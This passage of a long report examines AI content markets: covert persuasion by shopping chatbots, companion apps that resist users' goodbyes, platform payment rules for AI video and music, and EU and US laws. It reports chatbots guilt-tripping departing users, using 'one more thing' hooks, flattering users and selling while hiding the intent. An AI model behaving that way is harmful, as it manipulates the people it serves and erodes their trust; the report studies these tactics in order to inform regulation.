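| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement in a chat had no significant effect compared with search. Instructing the model to sell had a large effect, and labels didn't significantly reduce it. ChatGPT's labelled advertisements are closer to placement than to persuasion. Whether the persuasion harmed readers is less clear, since those who were talked into a book kept it, instead of taking $1, about as often as other readers kept theirs.

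OpenAI has started to test something closer to the persuasive chatbot. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an advertisement, though they at least know that a business is paying.

### Companion chatbots

Companion apps offer friendship or romance, so a company can prolong a conversation by having the chatbot object when the user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty.

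| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

Advertising doesn't explain the pattern well. Of the five apps with any manipulation, Chai had the lowest rate even though it carried advertisements. Replika carried no advertisements and manipulated users more than twice as often as Chai. All five apps sold premium features, so their companies had a reason to keep users even without advertisers. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium features and had no recorded manipulation, which shows that a companion app can let users leave freely.

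Users of some apps publish characters for others to talk to. Suppose two people write nearly identical pirate characters, but one always mentions a secret when the user tries to leave. If the app promotes characters by the number of messages they attract, the one with the secret will reach more people, even though the company didn't write it or train a model to behave that way. This is the same selection by creators that happens with videos.

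De Freitas and colleagues chose at random from the popular characters shown on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Their results can't show whether manipulation made those characters popular or whether the underlying model would have behaved the same way when playing any character. Comparing popular characters with rarely used ones on the same app would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

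| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

People stayed about six times as long after the last reply as after a polite goodbye, but the difference was only 82 seconds. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained why they stayed, and after other replies some wrote back in anger. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so people who actually need to leave might be harder to keep.

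The tactics also reach only people who say they are leaving. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, although the share was much higher in long conversations. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company that judged versions by session length would keep the "one more thing" hook, but it might drop the hook if it tracked users for six months.

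Other techniques don't depend on the user saying goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), companion users reported that their chatbots ended each turn with another question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest preceded conversations that went on more than twice as long as others. This correlation may not be causal, because people who are already attached may both invite such messages and stay longer.

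### Reasons to be accurate and brief

Subscriptions can reward companies for answering in fewer messages, because a subscriber who gets a correct answer in one message pays the same monthly fee as one who needs ten, but costs less to serve. Business customers also have reason to prefer a model that finishes the job quickly, especially if they pay by usage.

So far, subscriptions also bring in far more per person than advertising. In August 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or less than $1 each. A Go subscription costs $8 a month in the United States, or $96 a year. Persuading one user in 100 to subscribe would therefore bring in about as much as showing advertisements to all 100. This gives OpenAI a strong reason not to sacrifice trust for advertising, though that could change as advertising grows.

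Reputation also matters. Public complaints led OpenAI to begin withdrawing HH within three days. By November 2025, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

But people will also pay for a chatbot they are attached to, whether or not it is accurate. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate. Users had already made similar complaints about GPT-5, a less flattering model released in August 2025, and Altman responded that October by saying ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Users can now choose a "friendly" personality.

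## What happened when platforms changed who gets paid

Most of the producers interviewed were working for money. If payment drives what they make, a platform that stops paying for a kind of AI content should receive less of it. The drop should be largest among people who live on platform payouts and smaller among those who earn from courses or sponsorship. Some producers would switch to whatever the new rule still allowed. YouTube and several music services have changed their rules since 2025, so researchers could in principle test these predictions, but the companies have published few of the necessary figures.

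### YouTube's rules on AI video

In 2025 YouTube set out to demonetise mass-produced and repetitive videos, which it calls inauthentic content. A demonetised channel stays online, but YouTube stops sharing revenue with its owner. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, reports that YouTube also demonetised various channels that published AI-generated film trailers. It later terminated some trailer channels. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, argues that only this early action kept fake trailers from overrunning the site, but he gives no count of trailers before or after.

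In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. Within days YouTube had removed 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels, according to Kapwing's count in Digiday's *The state of generative AI in the creator economy* (2026). *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 16 channels had a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. If all 16 were among the 278 channels in Kapwing's earlier survey, they had about 16% of that group's subscribers but only 7% of its views.

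Deleting a channel is harsher than not paying it, because the owner loses the audience as well as the income. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know whether the owners opened new channels and whether other AI channels picked up the viewers. YouTube was also encouraging AI content at the time. An average of more than a million channels a day used its own AI creation tools in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *YouTube Expands AI’s Role in the Creator Economy*.

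The most detailed rules took effect on July 16, 2026. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) lists three kinds of channel that would find it harder to qualify for payment:

- channels built on repetitive AI-generated videos
- channels built on emotionally manipulative content
- channels in which AI avatars discuss sensitive topics

The rules don't ban AI videos. According to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026), they apply to everyone in the YouTube Partner Program, which pays creators advertising and subscription revenue.

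Whether a video is emotionally manipulative depends on its effect on viewers, not on how someone made it. Such manipulation resembles the gaming tricks in Immorlica and colleagues' model, in which a weak penalty could lower quality and only a strong one would lead creators to drop the tricks. The effect of YouTube's rule would therefore depend on how consistently the platform enforces it.

Southern (2026), in *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, reports that YouTube says it was clarifying existing rules rather than changing them. If its reviewers were already applying these rules, then who got paid did not change on July 16, only what creators knew, and comparing uploads before and after that date would understate the effect of losing payment.

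YouTube made other changes so close together that their effects can't be separated. It began labelling some AI videos automatically in May. In August it announced changes to the Partner Program, which has more than 3 million creators, to reward those who are active. YouTube (2026) calls these the first significant changes to the programme since 2018. A producer who uploaded less in September might have been reacting to any of these changes. YouTube has published no before-and-after figures for any of its steps on AI video.

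### Human creators caught by the rules

By June 2026, people who make videos by hand but never appear in them were complaining that YouTube's measures against AI had hurt them too. "Faceless" channels like theirs existed for years before the current wave of AI video. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. Faceless creators may well have lost views, but competition could be the cause instead of the ranking system. AI producers also make faceless videos, so human creators who use that format face more competition than those who appear on camera. To separate the two explanations, YouTube would have to show how often it recommended faceless and on-camera videos that viewers had rated equally highly.

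YouTube was also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Surveys can pick up dissatisfaction that watch time misses, but viewers often can't tell how something was made. Deezer (2025), a French music service, commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% couldn't distinguish fully AI-generated music from human work. A documentary made by hand might therefore score badly because its flat narration sounds like AI. YouTube could avoid this problem by asking viewers whether they were glad they had watched. Constantin also raises the concern that Google, YouTube's owner, might use the answers to train its own video models.

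YouTube's July rules partly address the faceless creators' complaint, since none of the three categories depends on whether the creator appears on screen. However, the rules cover payment, and the complaint was about recommendations.

Creators can correct some of YouTube's mistakes. Under the labelling system that YouTube (2026) introduced in May, they can change a wrong label, except in a few cases where it is permanent, such as videos made with YouTube's own AI tools. *YouTube Monetization Policy Changes 2026* (AIR Media-Tech, 2026), a guide by a company that serves creators, says that when a single video loses its advertising, a successful appeal typically restores revenue "going forward". That wording suggests that creators don't recover what they lost while they waited, which could be most of the earnings of a news video.

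YouTube apologised for at least one mistake. Kotzer links to a report about a man with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who uses an AI voice to talk. YouTube took away his payments and later restored them. A rule against synthetic voices would have caught him even if the detector were perfectly accurate, because his voice was synthetic.

### How AI tracks dilute a royalty pool

In December 2026 YouTube turned to music subscriptions. Music services pool subscribers' fees much as YouTube pools the advertising money from Shorts. They keep a cut and typically divide the rest according to each track's share of all streams. A subscriber pays the same fee however much they listen, so each extra stream reduces what the others are worth without making the pool larger.

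Suppose the pool holds $4 million in a month when subscribers play human-made tracks 980 million times. AI tracks add 20 million streams. Of these, 3 million come from people and 17 million are fake, generated by software to collect royalties. The table shows what an artist with a million real streams receives.

| Streams the service pays for | Total streams | Artist's income |
|---|---|---|
| All streams | 1,000 million | $4,000 |
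| All except fake streams | 983 million | $4,069 |
| Human-made tracks only | 980 million | $4,082 |

AI tracks cost this artist $82, and filtering out the fake streams recovers $69 of it. Refusing to pay for any AI track recovers only the remaining $13. AI tracks that nobody plays cost the artist nothing, however many there are.

Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that AI music accounts for 1% to 3% of the service's streams and classifies 85% of those streams as fraudulent. If both figures are right, real people listening to AI music generate only about 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams.

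Cheap AI tracks make this fraud easier to hide. A million fake plays of one song by an unknown artist would look suspicious, but spreading them across 10,000 tracks gives each track only 100. Deezer considers fraud the main motive for most AI uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*.

Some AI music has a real audience. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, reached more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025). The paper also notes that AI tracks can earn the same royalties as human work at a fraction of the cost. If the 3 million real plays in the example replaced plays of human-made songs, the artists who made those songs would lose about $12,000 in total. A rule against paying AI tracks would divide that money among all artists in proportion to their streams,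 so most of it would go to artists who hadn't lost those plays.

### YouTube's decision on AI music

YouTube announced on December 4 that it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from subscription revenue from YouTube Music and YouTube Premium. YouTube's post, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), describes the change as still rolling out, so there is no response to measure yet. YouTube will also recommend low-quality AI music less and let participating artists find and report AI imitations of their singing.

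Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with record companies, told the *Financial Times* that low-effort music was taking money from human artists, but that the effect on them had not been significant so far. He declined to say how much AI music was on YouTube. *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that music executives had lobbied YouTube for months to make the change. The decision may reflect YouTube's relationship with the record companies more than any measured loss to artists.

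Under the rule, producers can still earn advertising money from fully AI tracks, or they can make tracks that count as partly AI. GeekRadar's *YouTube is cutting fully AI-generated music out of subscription payouts* (2026) gives the example of an artist who sings and plays over a generated string section. Refining a track through many prompts doesn't make it partly AI. If subscription money matters to these producers, more of them will probably start adding their own singing or playing, and a count of fully AI tracks alone would then overstate how much the rule reduced AI music.

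YouTube relies on what music companies declare and on its own detection, and can classify a track even when the company leaves the field blank. GeekRadar notes that the announcement doesn't include an error rate or a timetable for royalty appeals.

### Deezer, Spotify and Tidal

The main music services have chosen different policies. *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) and *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) give these recent figures.

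| Service | Policy on fully AI tracks | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Labels them, doesn't recommend them and doesn't pay for fake streams | Nearly 90,000 new AI tracks a day in June 2026 |
| Spotify | Removes spam and unauthorised imitations, and labels AI personas | 75 million AI tracks removed and over 50 million more dropped from recommendations, as of October 2026 |
| Tidal | Stopped paying royalties in mid-2026 and starts deleting the tracks on December 9 | 43% of new tracks over 90 days, and about 27 million in the catalogue |

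The Spotify figure may overlap with an earlier total. In September 2025, the company had already reported removing more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in a year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*, and not all spam is AI-generated. Spotify's new badge for AI personas concerns "the artist's public identity", according to the company's statement in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Because the badge doesn't depend on how the music was made, a human singer could release a fully generated song without one.

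Deezer has the longest record. It launched its detection tool in January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 AI tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. By June 2026 that number had grown about ninefold, although Deezer kept AI tracks out of its recommendations and refused to pay for fake streams. Deezer credits these measures with keeping the audience for AI tracks small. They may have helped, but listeners might have ignored the tracks anyway. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) cites a report by the data company Luminate that found declining interest in AI music.

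Deezer's figures also suggest that AI tracks have so far added to human uploads rather than replaced them. AI tracks made up 34% of deliveries in November 2025, at 50,000 a day. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports 39% and 60,000 a day for January 2026, and the figures reached 44% and 75,000 in April. By these figures, other deliveries stayed at about 95,000 a day throughout, though some of those may be undetected AI tracks. The number of human artists could still have changed.

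Tidal's policy is the closest thing to a test of removing payment. On June 29, 2026, Tidal announced that wholly AI-generated recordings would earn no royalties. Music Business Worldwide reported that the rule applied immediately, but Tidal told 404 Media that it would affect royalties from July 15 (*Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI-generated music*). Either way, the rule was in force throughout the 90 days in which 43% of new tracks were wholly AI-generated. On November 6 the share passed 60%. Tidal concluded that labelling and demonetising weren't enough and announced the ban on November 24.

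These figures show that AI tracks kept coming in large numbers, but not that payment has no effect on production. Tidal's announcement gave no share for the months before the royalty cut, so nobody can tell whether AI uploads would have been even higher if Tidal had kept paying. Musicians also usually reach Tidal through distributors, which send the same track to many services at once. Because Tidal is small, a producer who loses its royalties can still earn most of the income that might drive production from Spotify and other services, and has little reason to make fewer tracks or even to remove Tidal from the list.

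*TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 96% of Tidal's tagged AI tracks had no plays in the previous three months, so they were earning nothing under any payment rule. Producers may upload them because another track costs almost nothing and has a small chance of success. If a track costs 10 cents to make and distribute, and one in 1,000 goes on to earn $500, each upload earns 50 cents on average. If a service halved that amount, the producer would still make an average profit of 15 cents per track.

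Tidal Upload would give a cleaner test. Independent artists use it to put music on Tidal directly and sell to fans, and Tidal's *AI Policy* barred wholly AI recordings from those sales too. A producer who used only Tidal Upload lost all income from such recordings on Tidal. If AI uploads fell there while AI uploads through distributors held steady, that would be good evidence that payment affects how much AI music producers upload.

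### Payment, ranking, labels and bans

Removing payment works best against fraud and against producers who depend on payouts. It does little to stop someone like the Burkinabè teenager, who was mainly advertising lessons. It can also come too late to make a channel unprofitable. Suppose a channel costs $300 to set up and earns $500 a month. If the platform demonetises it after six months, the owner has made a $2,700 profit and can start another. The owner would lose money only if the platform acted before the first payment.

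Ranking content lower shrinks its audience, which reduces the producer's income from sponsors and courses as well as from payouts. It is therefore a stronger measure than cutting payouts when a producer has several sources of income. But it doesn't stop streaming fraud, because the software that generates fake plays doesn't need a recommendation to reach a track.

AI labels leave the choice to the audience, so they reduce what producers earn only if listeners act on them. Before its ban, Tidal let listeners turn off all the recordings it had labelled as AI, which probably does more than a badge that people may not notice. Voluntary labels also depend on producers to admit that they used AI. Apple Music's tags, for example, rely on declarations by record labels and distributors.

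Bans directly reduce the supply on a platform, but they also remove work that people enjoy. Mistakes do more harm than under demonetisation, because a wrongly banned musician loses their audience as well as their income. Bans are also hard to enforce without good detection. Bandcamp, a music store, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI in January 2026. The law firm CMS notes that Bandcamp appears to rely on user reports and manual review, even though most people can't identify AI music by ear.

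Tidal uses detection software from Ircam Amplify, which says the software mistakes fewer than 0.02% of human recordings for AI. Tidal expects to reject at least 80,000 AI tracks a day. If those are 43% of deliveries, about 110,000 other tracks arrive each day. Even if the vendor's error rate is right, the software could wrongly reject up to 22 of them a day, or about 8,000 a year. Tidal has also tagged 27 million tracks as AI, or 6.3% of its existing catalogue, which implies roughly 400 million others. At the same error rate, up to 80,000 tracks could be wrongly tagged. Tidal's policy before the ban let artists appeal against a wrong tag through a support form. Boles found no report of an appeals process for the ban itself.

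### How to test a change in payment

A platform could get much better evidence by introducing a rule in stages. YouTube could identify channels that break its July rules, demonetise a random half of them at once and the rest three months later, then compare how much each group uploaded, including on other accounts with the same owner or bank details. If 40% of such channels normally stop uploading within three months, YouTube would need about 390 channels in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. It has millions of channels in its programme, so it should be able to find enough.

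That experiment would show how producers respond to losing their own payments, but not whether newcomers take their place. To find out, YouTube could introduce the rule in some languages or subjects before others and count all new AI uploads in each. It would have to keep its labels, recommendations and detection software the same during the trial, since a better detector would find more AI content even if producers uploaded less of it.

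For music, the services would need to agree on a date to stop paying for fully AI tracks. If Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube all stopped in the same month, producers would lose most of their streaming royalties at once, and distributors could count how many such tracks people submitted before and after. They would also need to count partly AI tracks, because producers might add a human voice. To check that any fall in submissions wasn't due to declining interest in AI music, they could compare uploads of AI tracks with uploads of AI music videos that still earned advertising money.

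Any of these trials should also measure whether audiences and human creators gained. A rule could halve the number of AI uploads without changing what anyone hears if most of the tracks it removed had no listeners. The platform would need to ask audiences how satisfied they were, record what human creators earned, and have people check a random sample of the penalised accounts to estimate how many were penalised wrongly.

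## Laws on addictive design, labelling and access to platform data

Several laws now cover parts of the market for AI content. They are binding, unlike the payment rules that YouTube, Spotify and Tidal wrote themselves and can drop at any time. The table groups the main laws by the part of the market they cover.

| Part of the market | In force in December 2026 | Passed or proposed |
|---|---|---|
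| The model or chatbot | EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation; companion laws in New York and California | Washington State's companion law (from January 2027); EU KIDS Act (proposed) |
| The generated item | EU AI Act's transparency duties; China's labelling rules | – |
| The feed | EU Digital Services Act | EU Digital Fairness Act (proposed) |
| Payments to creators | – | – |
| The evidence | Researchers' data access under the Digital Services Act | – |

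### Chatbots and the models behind them

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim of the technique or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone trained the model to manipulate. That matters when a chatbot has become manipulative because the company released whichever version brought users back. But significant harm is a high bar. The most effective farewell tactic that De Freitas and colleagues tested would hardly meet it, since it kept people for only an extra 82 seconds.

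New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during it, that they are talking to a machine. It also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure and, for users known to be minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

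People in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment chatted for 15 minutes before saying goodbye, so a reminder every three hours would never have appeared. An early draft of the California bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to keep checking an app, but legislators removed that part. Washington's law will address the problem more directly by requiring companies to prevent companions from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, such as acting hurt when the user wants to leave.

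Companies can object that these laws regulate speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage of the case, to treat Character.AI's chatbot output as protected speech. The judge also allowed a mother to proceed with product-liability claims against the company over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the speech question.

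The EU's proposed KIDS Act would go further than the state laws. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They also couldn't reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. That exception could allow a chatbot to take into account that a child had mentioned suicide the night before. Roeingh sees a potential gap in the proposal because it doesn't address how companies train models. But the duty covers the chatbot's behaviour, so it would apply whether that behaviour came from training, a prompt or a choice between versions. It would be harder to decide when a lonely teenager's attachment has become dependency.

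### Labels on generated items

The AI Act requires developers to mark their generators' output in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. The Act allows a less intrusive notice for art and satire. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May, the European Parliament and member states agreed to give developers of generators already on the market until December 2 to begin marking output.

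China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require more of platforms. AI generation services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one. Platforms must then check each upload and label it as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other traces of AI.

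The AI Act could apply to the Burkinabè teenager if he made his fake coup video today. He was advertising lessons, so the exemption for personal use probably wouldn't protect him, and the Act can cover people outside the EU when the output is used there. But European regulators are unlikely to pursue a 17-year-old in Ouagadougou. They can more easily enforce duties on the company that makes the generator or runs the platform, although a creator can often strip a video's metadata by recording the screen.

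Both sets of rules depend on how an item was made, not on its quality, so regulators do not have to define slop. Weedon and colleagues warn that broad definitions invite claims of bias or arbitrariness. One drawback is that a harmless cartoon may need the same label as a fake news report.

Labelling AI-generated messages also does less to limit their influence than legislators might hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels didn't significantly change that effect. In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment,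 labels and a warning didn't make a chatbot significantly less persuasive either.

Labels may have more effect on whether people engage with content than on whether it convinces them. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* cites an experiment in which a chatbot sold as well as human agents, but sales fell once customers learned it was a chatbot. A label on a fake coup video might therefore reduce its audience without making it any less convincing to those who watch.

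### When creators have a reason to disclose

If an AI label reduces a creator's audience, the creator has a reason to hide the use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* models this choice. A handmade item earns 1 in revenue, an unlabelled AI item earns *v*, and a labelled AI item earns *fv*, where *f* ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well viewers in that field accept AI.

The platform detects hidden AI with probability *β*. A creator it catches earns *fkv* − *p*, where *k* is a further loss of trust and *p* is a penalty. Creators who use AI therefore disclose it when

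*fv* > (1−*β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*).

With the study's illustrative values of *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8, and no penalty, creators will volunteer a label only where viewers value labelled work more than 77% as highly as unlabelled work (*f* > 0.77). In fields where viewers care most about authenticity, creators who use AI have the strongest reason to hide it.

A penalty changes this, but the platform sets the penalty that earns it the most money. Suppose it keeps 30% of revenue, a handmade item costs 0.5 to make and an AI item costs 0.2. The formulas then give these results:

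| Revenue from an unlabelled AI item | Platform's best penalty | Work by hand | Hide AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 27% | 21% | 52% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

In the first row, the platform would require disclosure even without a law, because the rule discourages AI use in fields where viewers dislike it. In the other two rows, it would earn more by relying on its own detection. In the last row, it wouldn't punish concealment at all, and most creators would conceal their use of AI. A law that required disclosure but left the penalty to platforms could therefore fail as AI improved.

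Disclosure also has drawbacks. It lowers creators' total profit throughout the model. In the first row, a disclosure rule raises the share of creators who work by hand from 13% to 48%. Average quality falls from 1.17 to 1.10 because the AI items are better. The model may understate the burden on human creators because it assumes that anyone wrongly flagged can clear their name at no cost.

### Feeds and the Digital Services Act

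The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to users' wellbeing, and to examine how their ranking systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means. They must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

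None of the DSA's articles mentions addictive design by name. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term first entered the operative provisions of an EU legislative text with the KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act proposals. The Commission has instead built its cases on the duties to assess and reduce risk. It has issued three sets of findings on feeds and addictive features in 2026:

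- In February, it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out.
- In July, it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).
- In November, it found that TikTok had failed to deal with "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

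All three are preliminary, so the companies can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine them. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

The November case comes closest to challenging engagement as a measure of what people want. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the system treats repeatedly watching or liking videos about weight loss as a positive sign of interest. Kleinberg and colleagues' party host faces the same problem with the empty bowl of crisps.

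TikTok tries to break up sequences of similar videos, such as sad ones, but its evidence that this works is weak. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report. TikTok rates the risk from online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. It supports the lower rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against rabbit holes deals with videos that break no rules, so removals don't show whether users still get many sad videos in a row. TikTok could instead measure how often users receive such sequences and how long they last.

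The Commission has also rejected TikTok's screen-time tools because users can easily dismiss them. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on November 11, would give users a switch to turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply to a design that manipulates people into watching for longer, even if they never pay.

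*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how much the default could matter. Suppose autoplay has the same effect as the more compulsive content in the earlier example, which cut the user's benefit from 4 to 1. If one user in 20 turns autoplay off, the average benefit rises only to 1.15. If it is off for everyone, the average rises to 4, but the platform loses about a fifth of its viewing. The proposal would ban interface tricks that undermine its rules, so a company couldn't simply hide the switch, but many people never change a default.

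### Design cases in American courts

In the United States, people have challenged the same features by suing for damages. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Plaintiffs therefore argue that the platform's design injured them, regardless of what the posts contained.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Google said it would appeal. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law in a case about child safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict.

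Neither verdict binds other courts, and $6 million is trivial for companies of this size. The Los Angeles case matters more as a sign of how juries might decide the thousands of similar claims. Those plaintiffs will still have to show that features such as autoplay caused their injuries, which is difficult when users encounter the features and the videos together. The Section 230 defence may be weaker for a feed like Meta's Vibes, because Meta's own generator helps to make the videos.

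Platforms also argue that choosing what to show people is expression protected by the First Amendment. This argument had mixed success against a California law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law, but it blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The court left open whether a feed that only responds to users' behaviour expresses anything. If it doesn't, a platform that ranks purely by engagement would have weaker protection than one that ranks by its own editorial judgement.

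### Payments for engagement

None of these laws sets rules for how platforms pay creators. The closest precedent concerns rewards for viewers. In 2024, the TikTok Lite app let users in France and Spain earn points for watching and liking videos and exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission opened a case under the DSA, and TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme throughout the EU.

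The Commission's 2026 findings on TikTok's feed concern app features and recommendations, not payouts. In principle, the Commission could argue that paying creators by the view also creates a systemic risk, and require a platform to change its payment formula. The Digital Fairness Act's rules on influencers would cover people who promote products "in exchange for payment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). They wouldn't cover a channel that earns advertising money from videos of a monkey, because it isn't promoting a product.

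An American law on payouts could face a free-speech challenge even if it didn't require platforms to remove any content. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that diverted criminals' earnings from books about their crimes, because it placed a financial burden on speech based on what the speech was about. A ban on paying for "slop" might fail for the same reason. A rule that changed the payment formula for every kind of video would probably have a better chance of surviving.

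### Researchers' access to platform records

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request public data, such as view counts, from very large platforms. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal records. A national regulator checks that applicants for internal records belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Their project must also help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge the measures against them.

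The Commission's detailed rules list users' exposure histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers can request. Researchers could use those records to measure what Kapwing couldn't with its test account, such as how often YouTube shows AI videos to new users and how quickly those users swipe away. Payment records would be harder to get, because researchers would first have to explain how payments contribute to a systemic risk.

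Platforms can object that a request for data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but they have to propose another way to provide suitable data. Privacy is a stronger objection, since a viewing history can reveal someone's health or politics. Regulators can respond by requiring researchers to work in a secure system that doesn't let them copy individual records.

The Commission has begun by enforcing access to public data. In October 2025 it issued preliminary findings on TikTok's arrangements for researchers, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access.

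Researchers can use Article 40 to request the results of experiments a platform has already run, but not to make it change its feed for a new one. TikTok's risk report doesn't show whether its safeguard against rabbit holes reduces the number of harmful sequences users receive. If TikTok has tested the safeguard on a random group of users, the results could show this.

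## Proposals to change what the market rewards

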